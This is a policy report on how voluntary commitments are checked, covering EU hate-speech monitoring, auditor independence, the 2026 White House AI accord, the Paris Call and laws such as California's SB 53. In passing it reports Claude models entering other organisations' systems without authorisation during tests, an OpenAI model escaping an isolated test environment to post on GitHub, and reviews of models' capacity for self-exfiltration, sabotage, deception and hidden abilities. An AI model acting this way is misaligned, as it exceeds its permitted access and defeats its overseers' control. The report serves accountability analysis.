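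Earlier data are consistent with the 2021 test. Michalon compared one group of organisations' results from official and unofficial rounds between 2018 and 2020. With few exceptions, platforms removed more of the reported posts within 24 hours during the official rounds.

The Commission then cancelled the 2023 round while it negotiated a new code with the companies. One participant told Michalon that the Commission didn't want to put extra pressure on them during the talks. It instead paid for an unofficial round, which the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), an umbrella group for many of the testers, organised that autumn. According to INACH's *Monitoring Report 2023* (2023), YouTube removed 12 percent of posts reported through ordinary user channels, Twitter 19 percent, Instagram 26 percent, Facebook 29 percent and TikTok 53 percent. Facebook removed 78 percent of posts reported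 through its trusted channel, so it could evidently act on such reports when it gave them priority.

The tests probably pushed the platforms to build faster review systems, and the platforms probably used these systems more fully when they expected a test. But the gains did not last, despite repeated testing. The platforms' results declined from 2019 to 2022 in the official rounds, where any advance warning should have helped them.

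The obvious remedy is to test all year. INACH and 21 organisations did so for two years from January 2023. The results that Michalon examined cover between about 1,700 and 7,200 cases per platform, and most companies fell well short of the code's target. Even then, INACH's *Fact sheet No. 10* notes that Facebook and Instagram became more responsive in a period that coincided with an unofficial monitoring exercise.

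### Whether platforms had promised removal, and who decided what was illegal

The companies had not promised to remove any particular share of posts, though the removal rate attracted much of the attention. They had agreed to remove posts "if necessary", after checking them against their own rules and, where needed, national law. A platform that reviewed every notice within an hour and rejected them all could have met the 24-hour target. The Commission itself sometimes implied that there was a removal target. Its 2020 factsheet described Twitter, which had removed 35.9 percent of the posts, as "not in target" on removals.

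The testers decided which posts to report as illegal, and no court ruled on their choices before the Commission counted them. In 2022 Facebook disputed 15.5 percent of the cases, Instagram 16.4 percent and YouTube 3 percent, arguing that the posts broke neither their rules nor the law. The Commission replied that this showed how complex such assessments are and called for more exchanges between the two sides. The disputes don't account for all the posts that stayed up, since Facebook left 30.9 percent online, about twice as many as it disputed.

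In 2016, the digital rights groups Access Now and EDRi denounced the closed talks between the European Commission and the companies. Scholars have examined the risk to free expression when a government asks private companies to police speech. A company that checks posts against its own rules first can remove legal ones without considering the law.

In answers republished by EUbusiness, the European Commission said the code gives governments no right to take down content and can't be used to make companies remove protected speech. The Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2019) called a 72 percent removal rate satisfactory because some of the reported posts might be legal. As evidence that platforms were taking care, it noted that they had removed 85.5 percent of posts calling for murder or violence against particular groups, but only 58.5 percent of those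 that used defamatory words or pictures.

These replies don't settle the objection, because the tests could detect only posts wrongly left up, not posts wrongly removed. The organisations reported only posts they believed to be illegal, so a platform that deleted every reported post would have scored perfectly. To measure wrongful removals, testers would also have had to report some offensive but lawful posts and count how many were taken down. That would have raised an ethical problem, since the posts would have belonged to real people.

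### The revised code since 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed a revised code under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Signing is still voluntary, but seven of the 12 signatory services have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and an independent auditor must now check each year whether these seven keep the code's commitments. The Commission can also use the code as a benchmark when judging whether they deal adequately with the risks the law covers, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026).

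The firm target is still to review at least half of the testers' notices within 24 hours. Silicon Republic's *Tech giants volunteer to tackle hate speech in EU* reported that the companies also promised "best efforts" to review two-thirds. Civil-society groups had asked to help write the new text. According to some of them, the Commission refused on the grounds that they hadn't helped write the first one. Not everyone wanted a stronger code, and Mor and Shany's *Something old something new* presents the code as part of a European drive to "intensify its control over online content".

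The first test under the new code ran from early November to mid-December 2025. The Commission concluded that the five platforms that received notices had kept their promise to review most of them within 24 hours. INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), which covers the same round but lacks data from two of the organisations, reports different results for YouTube.

| Platform | Response within 24 hours | No sign of assessment | Posts removed after an ordinary report |
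|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 82% | 0% | 39% |
| TikTok | 77% | 19% | 62% |
| Facebook | 72% | 5% | 60% |
| X | 55% | 41% | 53% |
| YouTube | 20% | 74% | 27% |

INACH counted only responses that its members could see. YouTube may have reviewed most of the notices promptly without telling anyone, which would keep its promise, or it may have ignored them. The Commission combined the testers' data with the companies' own, and all the tested platforms except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors. Many of the errors apparently occurred because testers used the wrong reporting channel. These mistakes may also help explain why Facebook and Instagram removed fewer posts reported through their trusted channels than through the ordinary ones, the reverse of the earlier pattern.

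INACH found considerable improvement in the 2025 test over its own 2024 round, in which YouTube replied to none of the ordinary reports (INACH, *2024 Monitoring Report*, 2024). The audits may have helped, but companies also had more reason to prepare for the 2025 test because it was the first official one in three years. The Commission warns that the method has changed too much for comparison with rounds before 2025, so nobody can extend the series from 2016 to show whether legal backing reversed the decline.

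Testers also found it harder to determine what counts as removal. X often hid a post only in the country where someone had reported it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, often limited a post's visibility instead of deleting it. No reported text or video in Maltese was removed, even when testers supplied translations.

Users' complaints now provide evidence too. Davies (2026) reported that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes over platforms' decisions, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and found that platforms were systematically failing to enforce their own hate-speech rules. People who appeal are not a random sample, but their complaints arrive all year, so platforms cannot prepare for them as they could for a particular test week.

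### Which pledges outsiders can test

Direct testing works when an outsider can prompt the promised conduct and see the result. Anyone can buy a device and check for a default password, report a software flaw and time the company's response, or generate an image with an AI tool and check it for a watermark. The tests must be cheap enough to repeat, and the company must be unable to tell them from ordinary use. IIHS has less trouble with the last condition in its braking tests than the hate-speech testers did, because a platform could assign extra staff to handle reports during a test, but a carmaker can't do the same for a car that has already left the factory.

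Direct tests also work better when the right answer is beyond dispute, as it is when checking whether a password works, but lawyers can disagree over whether a post incites hatred. When the answer is uncertain, testers can still measure how quickly a company responds. To measure its judgement, they first need an agreed set of cases, including some the company should reject.

Many of the most important AI pledges fail the first condition. No outsider can send a request that reveals whether a company guards its model weights against its own staff, tests a model thoroughly before using it internally, or would abandon a model that proved too dangerous. Trying to steal the weights would test the first pledge, but doing so without the company's consent would be a crime, and asking for consent would alert the company to the test. Someone has to go inside the company and examine its records to verify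 pledges like these.

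## Who does the checking, who pays, and the 2026 White House Accord

An auditor with access to a company's records can verify promises that outside tests cannot, for example by checking whether employees can copy the model weights. But the company has to grant that access, and it usually chooses and pays the auditor. A checker's independence therefore depends on who appoints it, who pays it, what it may see and whether it may publish what it finds. A consultant with inside access may see almost everything but be bound by contract not to discuss it, whereas a professor on a university salary who reads company web pages is free to publish but sees very little.

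| Checker | Who appoints it | Who pays it | What it may see | Whether it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, on automatic braking | Itself, as one of the pledge's brokers | Car insurers | The carmakers' filed figures, and any car on sale | Yes |
| CISA, on Secure by Design | Itself, as the broker | US taxpayers | What companies publish or choose to tell it | Yes, except who said what in its meetings |
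| Outside AI trackers, such as Wang and colleagues | Themselves | Mostly universities and donors | Published documents, and sometimes survey answers | Yes |
| Auditors under the 2026 White House accord | The company | The company | What the company agrees to show | Not settled |

### Insurers, agencies and self-appointed trackers

The car insurers that fund IIHS pay out when cars crash, so they gain if automatic brakes work and have no obvious reason to favor General Motors. Their interests differ somewhat from the public's, because insurers care about the total cost of claims, including many for minor damage such as dented bumpers. Even so, this arrangement is much better than having carmakers fund the body that rates their brakes.

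IIHS's role as a broker is a bigger problem for its independence than its funding. It helped write the braking pledge, forecast its benefits and announced each company's success, so a failure would have reflected badly on IIHS too. There is no sign that it altered any figures. But where the wording was disputable, as on heavier trucks, IIHS chose the reading that was easier for the companies to meet. An organization that hadn't helped write the pledge might have published the results under both readings.

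CISA had the same conflict, and the independent judge it hoped for has not appeared. A government body doesn't need the companies' money, but it depends on its political superiors for staff and permission. The same concern has come up over the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety. Its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The White House brokered the 2026 accord, so if the centre ever had to judge whether the signatories were keeping it, its staff might feel some pressure to find that they were.

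The outside AI trackers are the most independent of these checkers but have the least access. Nobody at OpenAI or Google could stop Wang and colleagues from publishing a low score, but they had to give many low scores because a company had published nothing.

### What happens when the audited company pays

Some of the best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where regulators required many factories to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, economists led by Esther Duflo randomly divided several hundred factories into two groups. One group kept choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements.

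Auditors chosen by the factories reported many readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The researchers made all these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the repeat measurements. Someone else can also retake a pollution reading, but much of an AI audit would be judgement, such as whether a test was thorough enough, and a lenient judgement is harder to expose than a false reading.

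AI companies still mostly choose their own reviewers. Anthropic has gone furthest in changing this, by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over who reviews its risk reports. The trust is separate from the company's management but still part of Anthropic's structure.

### Reviews with access to AI companies

METR, which also compares companies' safety frameworks, has done some of the most detailed outside reviews. In 2025 it examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before release to assess whether the model could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, by copying itself and surviving outside human control, or by sabotaging its developers. METR concluded that this was unlikely, partly because the model succeeded only about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours.

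For this review, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning, which users normally don't see, and answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model. METR's conclusion relied partly on those answers, so it depended on OpenAI's honesty. In return for the sensitive information, METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before publishing the report. METR disclosed this condition, but readers can't know whether it changed the report.

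Later that year METR reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the company's argument. Readers learn more from this than from a pass mark, because METR judged the conclusion separately from the quality of the evidence for it.

METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, but critics point to personal ties, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. METR investigated a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at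 METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to testing models.

The reply is partly fair, because barring everyone with a friend or spouse in the industry would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. But reviewers with such ties can disclose them before they start and step aside, without the field as a whole losing their expertise.

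The US government also reviews models, under a separate voluntary scheme. In June 2026 President Trump told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release, according to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) explains that during the review, the submitted models are to sit in high-security environments that log access in detail, and the company's own employees would have limited use of them. That would partly address the problem of companies using a model internally for months before any outsider tests it.

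The scheme compares well with a private audit on payment and access, but the government has kept its rulebook secret, so customers can't tell what a reviewed model has passed. Smaller developers that release their models for anyone to download also complain that they don't know whether they can submit a model at all. Some fear that customers will prefer rivals' products because those look government-approved.

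### What the six companies promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 fills two pages, one of them mostly signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, alongside President Trump. The text also has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, which quotes it at length. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models are to set up four layers of control:

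1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** Its staff make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
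3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent party assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. **A committee of independent board members.** It oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The clause on hacking responded to recent incidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during tests, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

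The accord is stronger than the earlier AI pledges in some respects. The 2023 White House commitments didn't provide for anyone to check them, and in Seoul the companies promised only to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". Under the accord each company must have an outside auditor, and the requirement isn't qualified by "where appropriate". The controls also have to operate during training, so a signatory can't argue that its duties begin only when it releases a model.

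The phrase "operating as intended" is weak because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company builds a filter to catch 70 percent of requests for help with making a nerve agent. An auditor who finds that the filter catches 71 percent can truthfully report that it is operating as intended. Another company might aim for 99 percent, reach 97 and get a worse report for a much safer product. In the braking pledge, by contrast, every carmaker had to pass the same test, which IIHS had written.

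The accord also names no penalty and no body to enforce it. The auditor's reports go to the company's own board committee. Independent board members have more authority to question managers than any outside critic, but their duties are to the company and its shareholders, who may not benefit if bad findings come out. If a committee received a damning report and did nothing, the public might never hear of it.

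The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could eventually produce a common audit standard, but the companies being audited would be writing it.

The administration has since taken on some of the follow-up. Its AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability". The task force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The accord itself gives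 the task force no sanctions to back up that warning.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the task force met the six companies and the White House announced a timetable. SpaceX appears on the December list in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, unless the company describes the team |
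| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether one exists, if the company or the auditor announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether it was published, and what it contains |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is keeping the accord | Whether the committee met, if the company says so |

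These dates make the pledge easier to check than it was in September, because anyone will be able to see whether a company has announced a roadmap by New Year's Day. The promise about the board committee is weaker, since each company only "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

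Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits. All six companies could therefore meet every deadline before any audit is finished. The board committees are also due to review compliance by the same day that the internal standards are due, so they may have no auditor's report to read and only days-old standards to judge compliance against.

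The companies are to hire their auditors a month before those standards are due. This timing may be sensible, because an auditor hired early can tell a company which of its proposed rules are too vague to audit. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later judge its own work.

As of early December, the White House had not announced any auditors, required qualifications or common standard for the audits. The companies have not promised in the accord to publish the findings. A signatory could satisfy the accord's wording by hiring a specialist AI evaluator, an accounting firm or a defence contractor. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading AI companies. That objection may rule out some of the people with the most experience. The alternatives discussed in September included ordinary businesses that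 already test AI for clients. Musk had suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, but some observers thought this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely.

### Whether an audit without a standard proves anything

The most developed criticism of the accord's audit clause comes from Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. Desai (2026) argues in *the giant loophole in the White House AI deal* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and customers and regulators wouldn't know how far to trust either assessment.

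Desai gives the example of a developer that hires a firm to test a narrow set of controls and receives a favourable report. If the firm also helped design those controls, it has a reason to approve them. If the main dangers fell outside the agreed scope, readers may still take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. The hardest situation is when the firm finds a serious flaw and the developer disputes the finding or tries to narrow the scope. A firm that wants to keep the contract must then decide how strongly to object.

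Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and have others review the quality of their work. Their reports should list what they left out as well as what they found. Accreditation, in which a recognised body vouches for an assessor's competence and impartiality, would help "where appropriate".

Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it would profit from a rule that steered the six companies towards firms like it. That calls for more caution about its remedy than about its diagnosis. The accord's text does lack the definitions the article says are missing, as anyone can check, and the Gujarat experiment independently supports the concern about conflicts of interest.

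The case for accreditation is less certain. It can weed out incompetent assessors, but an accredited firm that applies a company's own lenient standard will still return a clean report. Assurance firms are also better at checking some things than others. An accountant can establish whether staff reviewed every alert last month. Judging whether a model has a hidden dangerous ability takes people who study models. Desai accepts this and says an assessment needs both kinds of expertise. One new product tries to combine them by pairing SOC 2, a widely used examination of how a company protects customer data, with technical tests of AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter. That should suit a business buying an AI agent, but it is not obviously designed for the gravest dangers in the accord, such as help with biological weapons.

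An audit under the accord could still provide useful evidence without a common standard, as long as the auditor published the scope, the company's own targets and the results. Readers could then see that one filter had a target of 70 percent and another had a target of 99. If the findings stay private, the public will learn only that an audit took place.

### The case for letting companies choose

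According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the signatories present the accord as a way to earn public trust, and Zuckerberg pointed to its several layers of auditing and controls. Having layers makes some sense, because an internal team sees problems every day that a visiting auditor would miss, the auditor can notice what the team has grown used to, and the board committee can overrule managers who would rather ignore them both.

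The administration mainly argues that the companies know the technology best. "These people are not 12-year-olds," a White House official told Curi shortly before the accord. The official added that the companies disagreed about what they wanted and were free to hold back their own models if they thought the situation was so dire. After the signing, Trump said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

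A better argument for flexibility is that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier AI company well. If the White House had fixed a detailed standard in September, companies might have spent years satisfying outdated tests, as carmakers could have if IIHS had not replaced its original braking test. Letting six companies try different auditors could reveal which methods work. But outsiders can learn from the experiment only if they see the results, so this argument for leaving the method open doesn't justify keeping the findings private.

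Expertise also doesn't remove the conflict of interest, as OpenAI, one of the signatories, has acknowledged. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules and accountability mechanisms, and it includes third-party audits among its requirements. A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the audits and other central requirements depend on prerequisites that OpenAI doesn't state, and that some steps in its list of duties therefore have to come before others. The accord has a similar problem, because the companies are hiring auditors before anyone has settled what a good audit is.

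In September, after OpenAI had proposed a voluntary system for reporting incidents, Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI safety organisation SaferAI, welcomed what the companies were doing but told Curi that "it's only based on their goodwill and I don't think that's sufficient".

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six weeks after the accord, several governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both pledges. Microsoft, which hasn't signed the White House accord, signed the Paris Call, as did Mistral, which in June still had no safety framework despite promising one in Seoul. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

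Even the list of signatories is uncertain. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies. Government.nl's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine countries and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The call is open to new signatories, as Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reported. This may explain the extra countries but not the missing company.

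The Paris text is looser than the accord on outside checks. Developers promise to support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently admits no evaluators could argue that it already complies. In a more demanding passage, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. That would provide the external standard that the accord lacks, but only in countries whose authorities have set or recognised one.

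The Paris Call goes further than the accord on publication. Its signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format so readers can compare them. They agree to create a public repository that could include stress-test results. Governments also promise confidential channels for employees who want to report serious risks. This may be one of the more useful clauses for verification, because employees can reveal what a company has kept from its auditor.

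Developers also commit to being able to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use. Outsiders can't test that promise without the company's cooperation, and the call gives no deadline for keeping it. The French AI safety group CeSIA said the call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI have now promised to hire an auditor in one pledge and to publish findings in another, the Paris text. The promise to publish may not cover the auditor's report, because it applies to "our evaluations", which a company could read as tests of its models and not an audit of its internal controls. The Paris text also doesn't specify who decides which findings are too sensitive to publish.

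## When breaking a pledge breaks the law

None of the AI pledges from Washington, Seoul or Paris sets a penalty, but a company that breaks a voluntary promise can still break the law. The promise may have misled customers, or a statute may require companies to follow the safety rules they publish. A company may also have signed a code to show that it complies with a statute, and then ignored the code.

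### Promises that mislead customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can therefore act against a company over a promise that no law required it to make. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) lists three things it has to show:

1. The company made a claim, left out a fact or did something that was likely to mislead consumers. The agency doesn't have to prove that it actually fooled anyone.
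2. The claim would mislead people who are acting reasonably. If the company aimed it at a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
3. The claim is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes this for explicit claims, and it also treats claims that significantly involve safety as material.

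The FTC can't easily enforce a vague promise because it is hard to show that the promise was false. The agency generally doesn't pursue boasts that ordinary people don't take seriously, or opinions that a company honestly holds. A statement like "We care deeply about safety" contains almost nothing the agency can test. A promise of effort, like most of the Secure by Design pledge, is a little easier to enforce, but the agency would have to show that the company hardly tried.

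Vague wording doesn't fully protect a company, though. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. For example, an AI company might advertise that independent experts audit its safety controls when the experts looked at only two of those controls. The claim is literally true, but many customers would think the experts had checked all of them. A disclaimer in small print might not correct that impression.

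Pledges to governments raise a further difficulty because customers may never have heard of them. A company could argue, for example, that its promise at the Seoul summit did not affect anyone's choice of chatbot. That argument would be awkward for Meta to make about the 2026 White House accord, since Mark Zuckerberg said the accord was meant to give customers confidence.

The sanctions are also limited. Customers can't sue under section 5, and a first violation usually leads to an order about the company's future conduct. Large fines become likely only if the company breaks the order.

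### The carmakers' promise on location data

In 2014 the car industry adopted privacy principles for internet-connected cars, which nineteen companies signed. Under one principle, companies would tell police and other government agencies where a car had been only in response to "a warrant or court order", in an emergency, or with the owner's consent. The industry sent the principles to the FTC, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automotive Privacy* states that the participating companies understand them to be enforceable under section 5 of the FTC Act.

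In April 2024, two US senators reported that most of the carmakers they had asked were not keeping this promise. Eight companies said they would hand over location data in response to a subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval (Wyden and Markey, 2024). They were Toyota, Nissan, Subaru, Volkswagen, BMW, Mazda, Mercedes-Benz and Kia, although Volkswagen required a warrant for more than seven days of data. General Motors, Honda, Ford, Tesla and Stellantis required a warrant, but Ford adopted this policy only after talking to Wyden's office. Hyundai required a warrant or another court order, as the pledge allowed. Volvo did not respond at first, but by July it had indicated that it now required a warrant, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office (2024).

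The senators asked the FTC to investigate the eight companies for deception. Their case looked strong because the promise was explicit, it concerned sensitive information, and the companies had described the practice that contradicted it. Although carmakers could reply that few car buyers read a trade association's principles, the FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, and the industry had invited the agency to enforce this one.

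The trade group responded by repeating the promise, saying that carmakers gave location data to the police only in limited circumstances, such as when they received a warrant or court order, or when someone was in imminent danger. The Record's *Carmakers lying about requiring warrants before sharing location data, Senate probe finds* notes that this appeared to contradict what the carmakers had told Wyden, and the group did not explain the difference. A senior executive of the group restated the pledge that September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Carmakers Justify Police Data Sharing Amid Congressional Probe* (2024).

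In January 2025, the FTC accused General Motors of a separate violation, collecting and selling drivers' location and driving data without properly obtaining their consent. General Motors was one of the five companies that required a warrant from the police. The FTC has apparently never brought a case over the warrant promise.

Legal force alone did not make this pledge effective. The carmakers filed yearly figures on automatic braking, but nobody required them to report how they answered police requests, and outsiders had no way to check. The senators found out by asking the carmakers, and published their findings almost ten years after the industry made the pledge.

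### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible harm to consumers. The news came one day after technology leaders signed the White House accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*), but the investigation had begun in the summer. On 14 October the agency sent each company a demand for documents of more than 50 pages. The demand covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

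The latest reported step came on 26 October, when the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the agency didn't name them, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). That same day, Anthropic was pitching investors on its planned public share sale. Its filing for the sale warned them that the government would probably continue to give the company disproportionate scrutiny, and that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models.

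These demands serve to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, so they don't show that either company deceived anyone. Their reported scope doesn't mention the companies' pledges. But the request for marketing materials fits a deception inquiry, which would compare what a company told customers with what it did. The FTC can also compel companies to hand over internal documents, which Wang and colleagues could not do when they scored the 2023 White House commitments.

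The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the White House task force that is following up on the accord. Companies may take the accord more seriously because his agency can investigate them. But since he also helps run this voluntary programme, his decisions about whom to investigate could look political even when they are fair.

States have their own consumer protection laws. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

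### Laws that require companies to follow their own rules

California has gone further by turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. According to the bill, the major AI developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough. The law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws).

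The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Several of these duties fill gaps in the Seoul commitments:

- A company has to publish a report on a new model, including a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk, no later than the day it releases the model. The Seoul text set no deadline.
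- The framework has to cover risks from models that the company uses only internally. The company also has to send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.
- A company must not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.
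- A company must not punish the employees who assess or manage its gravest risks for reporting a violation to the state's attorney general.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company with these duties, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter a large one. A public finding that a company had ignored its own safety rules might hurt it more.

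New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk says large developers will have to implement, publish and follow their frameworks. The act also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Those rules could matter a great deal, because California's law contains no detailed standard for a framework.

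| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce the gravest risks; following the code is one way to show this |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
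| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws leave most of a framework's content to the company. California requires a framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds and the use of outside assessors, but it doesn't set the thresholds or require an outside audit. A company can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

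The law makes a company's promise binding only until the company changes the promise. Suppose a framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release. The company breaks the law if it skips the test while that promise stands, but it can delete the promise first and then release the model without the test, as long as it publishes the change and a reason in time.

### An alleged breach in California

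In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that tracks the Seoul commitments, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had placed this programming model in its "high" category for cybersecurity risk. Its framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

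OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report it published with the model, the company said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently over long periods. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the report was meant to clarify it.

OpenAI may well have intended this narrower meaning all along. But if a company can interpret an ambiguous rule in its own favour on the day it releases a model, the rule hardly restrains it. SB 53's good-faith exception wouldn't necessarily help OpenAI, because it covers misleading statements, not failures to follow the framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required, and only the attorney general can bring the case. Until then, the Midas Project's claim is a plausible allegation that OpenAI disputes.

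The law may also require companies to report fewer accidents than it appears to. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model after it escaped an isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. KQED discussed this and another OpenAI incident in relation to the law's requirement to report critical safety incidents to the state. Under three of the law's four definitions, however, an incident counts only if it causes actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a harmless post on GitHub met none of these definitions.

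### The European code of practice for AI

The European Union's AI Act gives companies a reason to sign a code without requiring them to. Under the act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control. The act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. But it describes the developers' duties only in general terms.

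The European Commission published the details in July 2025 in a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted it after consulting more than a thousand participants, including AI companies. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, assess a model's systemic risks before release, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents.

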